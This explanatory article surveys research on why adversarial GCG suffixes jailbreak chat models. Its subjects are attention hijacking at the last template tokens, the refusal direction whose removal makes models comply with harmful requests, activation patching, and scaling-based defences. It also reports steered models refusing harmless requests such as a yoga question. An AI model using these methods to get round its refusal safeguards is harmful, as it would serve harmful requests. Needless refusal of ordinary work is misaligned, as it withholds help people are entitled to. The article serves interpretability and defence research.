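# Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's attention hijacking account of jailbreaks, compared with other accounts of refusal

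## How tokens pass information in a transformer, and what an adversarial suffix is

Developers train chat models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway. Some jailbreaks add an adversarial suffix to the end of a harmful request. The suffix is a short, usually unreadable string found by computer search. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced the effect of these suffixes to attention, the mechanism in the model that carries information from one word of a text to another. By their account, information from a successful suffix displaces information from the harmful request at the last few positions before the answer begins, and the suffixes that do this most strongly tend to work on the most requests. Earlier researchers had described jailbreaks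 as weakening an internal signal for refusal, called the refusal direction.

### The residual stream, attention and MLP layers

All the models in this debate are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every vector without overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term residual stream for the running total at each position, which is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream does no processing itself but carries information between layers, and whatever one layer writes into it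 stays until a later layer cancels it.

Each layer makes two additions. For the token at position $i$ in layer $\ell$,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). The MLP works on one position at a time. It can transform what a token's vector already contains, but it cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the text.

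Attention does the fetching. An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. For a given position, a head computes a score $s$ for that position itself and for every earlier one, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head multiplies the vector at each position $j$ by a matrix specific to that head, which determines what information it copies. It then scales each result by the weight $w_{ij}$, which determines how much position $j$ contributes, and adds the sum to the residual stream at position $i$. One token attends to another when it gives the other a substantial weight.

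MLPs process each position separately, so information from an earlier token can reach the end of a prompt only through attention heads, either directly or by way of intermediate tokens. Blocking attention between two groups of tokens therefore removes the only direct route between them.

### A chat prompt with a suffix in it

A chat model processes a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens, including formatting tokens that the user doesn't see. A few of these open the user's turn. The request comes next, and in an attack the suffix directly follows it. A few fixed formatting tokens, called the last template tokens, then close the user's turn and open the model's. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the vector at the final template token.

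The order matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the vectors at the request's positions. It can affect the answer only through later positions, either by way of the last template tokens or because the answer's tokens attend to it directly. The last template tokens are the same in every conversation, so any difference between their vectors in harmful and harmless prompts comes through attention.

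Ben-Tov and colleagues studied suffixes generated by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG searches automatically for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't select for readability, so the results usually look like noise. Unlike a handwritten jailbreak, such as a sentimental cover story, a GCG suffix gives a reader no clue to why it works.

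A suffix that GCG produces for one request often works on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues define a suffix's universality as the share of a fixed set of 741 harmful requests on which it succeeds. A classifier grades each answer from 0 to 1, and a suffix succeeds if the answer scores at least 0.65. They produced 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request, on Gemma2-2B-it, a small chat model. Most worked on more than 2% of the set, and the most universal worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues wanted to know what the highly universal ones have in common.

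### Following one fact through the network

Their main tool came from research on how models recall facts, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They used about 1,200 factual sentences per model and kept only those that the model completed correctly.

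In the example, "Beats Music" is the subject and "is owned by" expresses the relation. The model predicts the next word from the vector at "by", so information about both the company and ownership must reach that position. To find out when each arrives, Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout. They blocked attention from the last position to a chosen group of tokens by setting the scores between them to minus infinity in every head, which makes the weights zero. They then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They did this for one window of layers at a time, moving the window up through the network. It was nine layers wide for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

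Blocking the relation tokens lowered the probability most in earlier layers, by 35% to 45%, while blocking the subject tokens lowered it most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60%. The model therefore brings the relation to the last position first and the subject later, whether the subject stands before or after the relation in the sentence. Nearly all of the subject's effect came from its final token, here "Music". When Geva and colleagues left only that token open in GPT-2, the model usually still made the same prediction. When they left open only an earlier subject token, the prediction typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability.

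To find out why the subject arrives so late, Geva and colleagues looked at what builds up at the last subject token before then. They took the token's vector at a given layer, ran it through the model's final output step as if the network ended there, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2, the list included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. They also counted how many of the 50 occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. Before the first layer, the average of the subject's token vectors gave only 4.1% in GPT-2.

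The MLP layers supply most of this material. In GPT-2, cancelling the early MLP additions at that position, ten consecutive layers at a time, cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention there cut it by less than 30%. For "Beats Music", one of the dominant MLP contributions in layer 20 raises the scores of Apple, iPod, iOS and software.

By the upper layers, the vector at "Music" holds many associations and the vector at "by" holds the relation. Attention heads at "by" then extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. In 68.2% of the sentences in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, the attention addition at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% and 41% for the MLP additions. In GPT-2, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector at that point, so the heads were doing more than copying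 its top word. When Geva and colleagues replaced the later subject vectors with less developed ones from early layers, this extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

Reading a half-finished vector through the output step only approximates its content, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, and the approximation is poor in early layers. The knockout results do not depend on that reading. The role of the MLPs also varies between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models and confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen and DeepSeek models. One of the three models in the hijacking study is a Qwen model, but this does not undermine the study's use of knockout, which relies on attention being the only route between positions,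 not on where a model stores its facts.

### What a knockout changes

Ben-Tov and colleagues applied this method to jailbreaks. They stopped later groups of tokens, one group at a time, from attending to the suffix, and checked whether the jailbreak still succeeded. Geva and colleagues had blocked only a few layers at a time, and noted that information might already have crossed in a layer below the blocked ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues ruled this out by blocking each link in all layers at once. Their result therefore shows which positions the information has to pass between, but not in which layers it passes.

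There is a further complication in both versions. Because the block comes before the softmax, the remaining weights still have to sum to one, and the blocked tokens' share goes to the others. If the blocked group $B$ had a total weight of $W_B$, every other weight becomes

$$w'_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{1 - W_B}$$

Suppose an attention head at the last template token gives 0.70 of its weight to the suffix, 0.05 to the request and 0.25 to everything else. Blocking attention to the suffix more than triples the request's weight, to about 0.17. If the model then refuses, it may be because the suffix's contribution is gone, because the request now contributes more, or both. On the hijacking account these effects are linked, since the suffix is supposed to work partly by reducing attention to the request, but a knockout can't separate them. Scaling down the suffix's contribution after the softmax would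 separate them, because it leaves the other weights in that layer unchanged.

The distinction probably mattered in one case in the 2023 experiments. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first token of a sentence hurt the prediction substantially, whatever the token was. When they reran the experiment with the first position left open, the two peaks remained, but the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. A likely reason is that the first token often serves as an attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to warrant. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved for a simple task that a softmax model needs such a sink. The attention weights must sum to one, so even when a head should contribute nothing, its weight has to go somewhere harmless. Blocking the sink shifts that weight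 onto tokens with real content, which disturbs the computation even if the first token held no information about the answer.

Researchers still use knockout widely, and recent work clarifies how to interpret its results. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, warn that a knockout with no effect does not show that the model ignores the information, since other routes may compensate. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds controls that block other kinds of links in the same layers, to separate the effect of losing one route from the general disturbance of blocking any link.

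### The MLP layers

Geva's earlier work dealt with the other half of the layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that MLP layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed to read them as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ is a vector that the layer compares with its input $x$. The better the match, the larger the coefficient $f(x \cdot k_i)$, and the more of the corresponding value vector $v_i$ goes into the output. Geva and her co-authors sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed annotators the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features,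 such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers tended to match topics, such as television shows.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied the value vectors in a follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They listed the 30 words that each vector promotes most and had annotators look for a common concept, such as food and drink. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, 55.1% of the listed words belonged to such a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were about 37% and 16%. They also found that MLPs shape a prediction mainly by raising the scores of candidate words, and much less by lowering the scores of other words.

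Ben-Tov and colleagues measure only what attention moves to the last template tokens and leave the role of the MLPs to future work. This is a sizeable omission for refusal, because Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models before and after chat training and found that late MLP layers write most of the refusal signal. But those MLPs can use only the information that has reached their token position, so a suffix that controls what attention moves there could change what they write without acting on them directly.

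## The refusal direction, and how a suffix weakens it

Researchers usually measure a model's tendency to refuse along a direction in the residual stream. The further a token's vector points along this direction just before the answer begins, the more likely the model is to refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 13 open chat models. They also used the direction to examine an adversarial suffix and saw attention move from the request to the suffix, a year before the hijacking study.

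### Two averages and a difference

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful requests from public safety test sets and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each layer $\ell$ and each last template token $i$, they averaged the residual stream over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{\ell}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_i^{\ell}(t)$$

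Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts and $B$ the set of harmless ones. Averaging cancels much of what varies between requests, such as topic and phrasing, and leaves what separates the two groups. The length of $r$ is the distance between the group averages.

This gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a further 32 requests of each kind. For each model, they kept the one that best turned refusal on and off while changing the model's other behaviour least.

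That selection is the basis for the name "refusal direction". The averages compare harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones, and in ordinary prompts these two distinctions are nearly the same. Arditi and colleagues accept that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something with no simple name.

### Removing the direction and adding it

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In one test, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction by deleting only the component along $r$ from each vector, in every layer and at every token. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after this change they largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. Arditi and colleagues measured this by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry"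 and by using a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. The classifier is needed because the phrase search would also count gibberish as a non-refusal.

In the other test, they added $r$ to the residual stream, only at the layer it came from, while each model processed 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

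Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their tests support this for the models and requests they used, but don't show that the direction is unique. Another vector might pass the same two tests, and later researchers looked for one.

### One suffix in one model

For the suffix study, Arditi and colleagues used the smallest of their models, Qwen 1.8B Chat, and a single adversarial suffix that worked on many requests. They took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one three times: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controlled for the effect of adding any text at all. They also used 128 harmless requests as a baseline.

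At the last token of the prompt they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction:

$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{x \cdot r}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

The similarity was high for the plain harmful requests and stayed high with a random suffix. The adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of the harmless requests.

To find out where the loss came from, they used the fact that the residual stream is a sum. With $\hat r$ for the refusal direction scaled to length one, the projection of the stream onto it after layer $L$ splits into separate contributions:

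$$\hat r \cdot x^{L} = \hat r \cdot x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\hat r \cdot a^{\ell} + \hat r \cdot m^{\ell}\right)$$

Each attention term $a^{\ell}$ is a sum over heads, so each head's contribution to the refusal direction can be computed separately. Arditi and colleagues picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed far less than they did with a random suffix or no suffix.

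These heads normally attend to the request, where the harmful content is, but much of their attention moved to the adversarial suffix when it was added. Arditi and colleagues write that the suffix "hijacks" the attention of these heads, so both the word and the basic observation predate Ben-Tov and colleagues' paper.

Arditi and colleagues present this as a partial account, limited to one model and one suffix. They observed the shift in attention but did not intervene on it, either by forcing the eight heads back onto the request to see whether refusal returned or by blocking their attention to the suffix. The heads may have written less to the refusal direction because they no longer attended to the request, or because the suffix tokens supplied content that pointed away from refusal, and the shift in attention could even have been a side effect.

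The method also counts only what a head writes directly to the refusal direction. It therefore misses heads that pass information to an MLP, which then writes the refusal signal, even though late MLPs play a large part in refusal. The method included no intervention, but Ben-Tov and colleagues later added one with their knockouts.

### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Other successful suffixes also reduce similarity to the refusal direction. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes per model for four models, with 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. The models were Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Vicuna (13 billion), an older model that is easy to jailbreak. In all four, the three most successful suffixes strongly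 reduced the similarity, while the three least successful barely changed it.

Ball and colleagues then asked what predicts whether a suffix made for one request works on another. They defined a suffix's push as the drop it causes along the refusal direction:

$$\Delta = r \cdot x(\text{request}) - r \cdot x(\text{request with suffix})$$

In every model, a larger push was associated with more success across 990,000 pairings of suffix and request. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and by about 35 in Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests was a weak predictor of success.

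When Ball and colleagues put several measures into one statistical model, the push remained the strongest predictor of success in three of the four language models. In Vicuna, the request's alignment with the refusal direction before any suffix was added was a stronger predictor. They also measured how far a suffix moves the vector at right angles to the refusal direction. After they controlled for the push, more of this sideways movement was associated with more success in Qwen and Llama 3.2 and with less in the other two models. Together, the measures explained 69% of the variation in success in Qwen but only 19% in Llama 3.2.

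A strong correlation between push and success is unsurprising, because push measures the model's state shortly before it answers and success measures the answer itself. The correlation confirms that the refusal direction is a good indicator of whether the model will refuse, but it doesn't explain how a suffix changes the model's state along that direction.

Readable jailbreaks also affect the refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its experiments, the features tied to refusal were much less active when a reworded harmful request got through, while features tied to harm behaved differently from model to model.

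### One direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that there is a single direction. They trained vectors to turn refusal on or off in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, rather than taking the difference between average activations. The trained vectors had fewer side effects than the averaged direction. Gemma 2 2B normally scores 55.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Removing the averaged direction lowered the score to 47.8, while removing the trained one lowered it to 51.4. The averaged direction evidently represents some things besides refusal.

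They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. A cone, in their sense, contains every mixture of a few basis directions $b_i$ with weights that are not negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

A cone with two basis directions at right angles is the quarter-plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it. Larger models supported higher-dimensional cones. In Gemma 2 2B, quality dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

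The basis directions are perpendicular, which makes the result more interesting than if directions close to a working one also worked. Being perpendicular does not make them separate mechanisms, though. Removing one direction leaves the component along a perpendicular one unchanged at that point in the network, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the removal can still change that component there. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

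Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this condition, although each new one tended to affect refusal less than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together suppressed refusal more than removing one, as expected if they act through partly separate mechanisms. However, Wollschläger and colleagues note that they trained all the directions towards the same example answers, so the directions may be less distinct than they appear.

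Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 categories of requests, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, requests that treat the model as a person, tasks beyond its abilities, questions with missing information, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For each category, they computed a difference between averages in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

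The resulting directions differed. Typical cosine similarities in Gemma were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to directions for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

The directions were almost interchangeable, however, when used to make a model refuse. Joad and colleagues added each direction to each model and tested it on 100 requests that called for refusal and 100 that did not, chosen so that the models refused half of each group without steering. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, steering raised refusals to at least 88% in the first group and at least 85% in the second. The models refused more requests in both groups and became no better at telling the groups apart. The two exceptions both involved the direction for incomplete requests,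 which had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

The manner of refusing did vary. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, the models stressed that they were not human. With the direction from incomplete requests, they briefly expressed confusion, and with some of the safety directions, they moralised. Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. The categories share a small core of refusal features, while a long tail of other features is specific to particular topics or styles.

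Removing directions revealed larger differences than adding them. Joad and colleagues report that safety refusals collapsed when they removed the direction for ordinary safety refusals, while the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. On a test set pooled from all categories, the same removal turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, less than the collapse in safety refusals would suggest. Removing a single direction averaged over requests from all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers.

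The last figure helps to show that one vector can still control most refusals in these models, if it comes from a broad enough sample. The stronger claim, that refusal consists of a single direction, fails because several vectors can control it. The one that Arditi and colleagues computed reflects the harmful requests they averaged over. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of jailbreaks in 18 languages, treats the cones as a refinement of the earlier result, which seems right.

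The correction matters little for the suffix experiment, because its requests were harmful, like those used to build the direction. A large fall along that direction is still good evidence that refusal has weakened, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Ifebi and colleagues found that harmful requests in some less widely used languages never trigger the refusal direction strongly, so a low reading need not mean that something suppressed it. A fall along one direction also doesn't rule out other changes caused by the suffix, and the data of Ball and colleagues include sideways movements.

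### How much depends on the last template tokens

Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at the last template tokens because the model begins its answer right after them. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that safety training leads models to rely too heavily on the information gathered at these tokens, and that jailbreaks exploit this.

They studied six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. First they compared where the final token attends in harmful and harmless requests of equal length. When the request was harmful, attention tended to shift from the request towards the template. In one head of Llama 3 8B, attention shifted from the noun "tea" in a harmless request to the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one.

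This seems to conflict with the finding that the eight heads in Qwen normally attended to the request. But Arditi and colleagues chose those heads because they wrote to the refusal direction, whereas Leong and colleagues looked at all heads, in other models. Information can also travel in two steps, from the request to an earlier template token and from there to the final token.

Leong and colleagues tested the template's role with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another. They replaced the activations that the final token of a harmful prompt read from earlier positions with the corresponding activations from a harmless prompt. They did this either for the request or for the template tokens before the final one, starting with the attention heads that mattered most. They scored the result by projecting the final token's last-layer vector onto the difference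 between the harmless and harmful averages. This measure separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy.

Patching the template tokens in a few heads moved the score a long way towards compliance. Patching the request moved it much less, and in most models a wide gap remained no matter how many heads the patch included. The experiment indicates that the final token gets its information about harm mostly from the template tokens, which must have got it from the request.

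The effect also appeared in full answers. Leong and colleagues kept the template tokens patched while the models wrote their responses, without changing the requests. The models then complied with harmful requests about as often as they did under purpose-built jailbreaks, or more often.

They also tracked a signal of harmfulness through the layers of Llama 3 8B during real attacks, including some with machine-generated suffixes. At the template tokens closest to the answer, the signal in failed attacks started low and rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of a plain harmful request. In successful attacks it rose only a little, and it was lower than normal at every template position.

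To remedy this, Leong and colleagues check for harmfulness while the model writes its answer. They use a probe built at the template tokens, which also recognises harmful text in the answer. When the probe detects harm, their method adds the harmfulness direction to the residual stream, which triggers a refusal. Against machine-generated suffixes, this cut the attack success rate from 62.3% to 5.7% in Gemma 2 9B and from 29.6% to 3.1% in Llama 3 8B. An attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the request still succeeded 11.9% of the time against Gemma and 16.2% against Llama.

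Leong and colleagues call this a proof of concept and do not claim that every safety-trained model has the weakness. Their method does not change the model's weights, so a suffix can still distort the decision at the template tokens, and the probe has to detect the harmful answer after the model has started writing it.

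## How a suffix dominates the last tokens before the answer

Leong and colleagues' experiments suggest that the decision to refuse depends heavily on the information that reaches the last template tokens from the rest of the prompt. An adversarial suffix sits directly before those tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether GCG suffixes work by controlling that information, and whether the degree of control explains why some suffixes are much more universal than others. Their experimental figures come from the June 2025 version of the study. A revised version appeared in TACL, a computational linguistics journal, and its abstract keeps the main conclusions.

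Most of the data come from Gemma2-2B, though Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Pairing every suffix with every request in the set gives nearly 900,000 possible prompts, enough to vary the suffix while keeping the request fixed, or the reverse.

### Blocking the path from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether a suffix acts through the last template tokens by using attention knockout to stop those tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. The model almost always went back to refusing, even though the suffix remained in the prompt and the answer's tokens could still attend to it directly.

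The direct route alone is therefore rarely enough for a jailbreak, but it may still help once the route through the template tokens has taken effect.

Perhaps the suffix only has to make the answer begin by agreeing to help. Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. It teaches a model to open with a refusal, but does much less to teach it to turn back after a compliant opening. If a suffix exploited only this weakness, its influence on the template tokens would stop mattering once the answer had opened with agreement.

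Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by blocking the path from the suffix to the last template tokens and making the answer begin with agreement. For most suffixes, the model still refused. The suffix must therefore do more through the template tokens than produce a few compliant words. A likely reason is that the answer's tokens keep attending to the template tokens as the model writes, and so draw on whatever information those tokens hold.

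This result limits how far Qi and colleagues' argument can explain GCG, without contradicting the argument. Training could act mostly on the opening of the response and still leave the model some ability to recover, which a suffix would have to overcome. The knockout may also have made recovery easier than usual, because it raises the weight of the harmful request.

### Copying what the template tokens receive

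A knockout tests only whether a jailbreak needs a path. To test whether the information arriving by that path is enough to cause the jailbreak, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching at the last template tokens on 300 matched pairs of prompts. From the knockouts and the patching together, they concluded that GCG depends on a "shallow, critical mechanism" at these tokens.

However, the patch copies everything that the last template tokens receive, not only the suffix's contribution. In a successful jailbreak, those tokens may have received a great deal from the suffix and unusually little from the request, and the patch copies both features at once. It also copies whatever the template tokens have passed to one another.

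Patching can therefore locate the jailbreak at these positions, but it cannot attribute the effect to the suffix's contribution alone. The knockout links the effect to the suffix, though redistributed attention weight complicates that result. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is strong evidence that the path from the suffix to these positions matters. They don't show how much of the effect comes from information the suffix adds and how much from missing information about the request.

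### The dominance score

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues needed to measure how much of the information reaching the last template tokens came from each part of the prompt. Attention weights alone are a poor measure because a large weight on a short vector can contribute less than a small weight on a long one, and vectors from different tokens can cancel each other out.

The dominance score uses the contributions themselves. For a group of tokens $S$, such as the suffix, the contribution to position $i$ in layer $\ell$ is the sum over all heads $h$ and all tokens $j$ in the group:

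$$c_{S\to i}^{\ell} = \sum_h \sum_{j\in S} w_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, v_j^{\ell,h}$$

Here $w$ is the attention weight and $v$ is the vector that the head has prepared from token $j$. Adding the contributions of all groups gives the attention output $a_i^{\ell}$. The dominance score is the part of that output which comes from $S$, measured along the output's own direction:

$$D_{S\to i}^{\ell} = \frac{c_{S\to i}^{\ell}\cdot a_i^{\ell}}{\lVert a_i^{\ell}\rVert^2}$$

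Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers, and the suffix contributes $(3,-1)$, the request $(0.5,1)$ and the rest of the prompt $(0.5,0)$. The total is $(4,0)$, whose squared length is 16.

| Group | Contribution | Dot product with the total | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | $(3,-1)$ | 12 | 0.75 |
| Request | $(0.5,1)$ | 2 | 0.125 |
| Rest | $(0.5,0)$ | 2 | 0.125 |

The scores always add up to one because the contributions add up to the total, but an individual score can be negative or greater than one. If the suffix contributed $(5,0)$ and everything else contributed $(-1,0)$, the total would again be $(4,0)$, but the suffix would score 1.25 and the rest −0.25.

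In the table, the request's second number is 1 and the suffix's is −1, so they cancel. Neither counts toward the score, because the total has no component in that direction. But if the second number encoded a warning about harm, cancelling it could be the suffix's most important effect. A dominance score measures a group's share of the final mixture, which may differ from its effect on the model's decision.

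The score is also relative, so a suffix can reach 0.75 because it contributes a lot or because the request contributes very little. It measures how much a suffix contributes but ignores the content, so two suffixes could have the same score while one adds information that favours compliance and the other adds something irrelevant to refusal. By itself, a high score would show that a suffix makes up a large share of the contribution at the last template tokens, but the knockouts are needed to test whether the jailbreak depends on it.

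### GCG compared with other suffixes

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six types of suffix to test whether any text placed just before the last template tokens would dominate them simply because it is close. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others.

Position alone cannot explain this gap, because all the suffixes occupy the same place in the prompt. Something about the strings that GCG finds gives them an unusually large share of the attention output. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks, which may be one factor.

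A suffix can displace most of the request's information from the last template tokens, which weakens the request's influence at the point where the answer begins. The request's own vectors remain intact, however, and each new token of the answer can attend to them directly, so the model can still answer what the user asked.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

When an attacker moves a suffix to another request, the suffix stays the same but the request's contribution changes. If the suffix accounts for most of what reaches the last template tokens, those tokens should end up in a similar state whatever the request is. With a weaker suffix, the request has more influence on that state, so the suffix's success should depend more on the request.

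As an invented example, suppose that requests contribute between 0.5 and 2 units, all in the same direction as the suffix, and ignore the rest of the prompt. A suffix that contributes 6 units then makes up between 75% and 92% of the total, so it dominates for every request. A suffix that contributes 1 unit makes up between 33% and 67%, so it outweighs some requests but not others.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found the expected relationship. They compared each suffix's dominance with its universality using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how two measures order the same items. With $n$ suffixes and no ties, it is

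$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between a suffix's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, and 0 means that there is no consistent tendency for one to rise or fall with the other. The correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 in Gemma2 and 0.62 at layer 21 in Qwen2.5. The June 2025 version gives no corresponding figure for Llama.

These correlations are substantial for a measure that doesn't account for what the suffix contributes, but they leave much unexplained. Squaring them shows that a linear relationship between the two rankings accounts for about 30% of the variation in either ranking in Gemma2 and 38% in Qwen2.5. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, picking the more dominant of two random suffixes would identify the more universal one about 69% of the time in Gemma2 and 72% in Qwen2.5, compared with 50% for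 guessing.

Some of the remaining variation may come from the content of the suffix's contribution and from how the MLP layers process it. Requests also differ in how firmly a model refuses them. Each correlation uses dominance in a single layer, but a suffix could act through several.

Hijacking might not explain the correlation, because some other property could make suffixes both dominant and universal. But Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that encouraging hijacking produced suffixes that were up to five times as universal in some cases. That makes an accidental association unlikely, although it doesn't show that dominance is the only property that matters.

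### Reducing the largest contributions

If successful suffixes depend on unusually large contributions, shrinking those contributions should weaken the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore built a defence that scales down the top 1% of contributions without retraining the model.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested the defence on a mixture of prompts, 60% of which were successful jailbreaks without it. With the defence, the success rate fell to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models, a relative reduction of 60% to 85%. That reduction is the useful comparison, because the starting rate reflects how they sampled the prompts and does not indicate how often GCG succeeds in general or how vulnerable the models are.

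Performance on ordinary tasks changed little. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured it with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions. They report a loss of at most 2%, though their results include a 2.2-point drop on AlpacaEval for Gemma2. Evidently the models don't need their largest contributions at full strength for most ordinary tasks.

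The defence also helps clarify the knockout results. It scales contributions down after the softmax, so it does not shift the suffix's attention weight to other tokens in that layer. The fall in attack success therefore suggests that the size of the dominant contributions itself matters, and that extra attention to the request does not fully explain the knockout results. This evidence is imperfect, because a change in one layer can alter the attention weights in later layers, and the top 1% of contributions may not all come from the suffix.

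The result is stronger as evidence about how GCG works than as a complete protection against jailbreaks. The method targets influence that is concentrated in a few large contributions, so a jailbreak that works in another way could escape it. The least protected model also still complied with 24% of the test prompts.

### Beyond the 2024 observation

Arditi and colleagues had seen attention move from the request to the suffix, but only in one model and with one suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues examined many suffixes and intervened on the path between the suffix and the last template tokens. Their knockouts show that this path is usually necessary for a GCG jailbreak, which observing a shift in attention could not establish.

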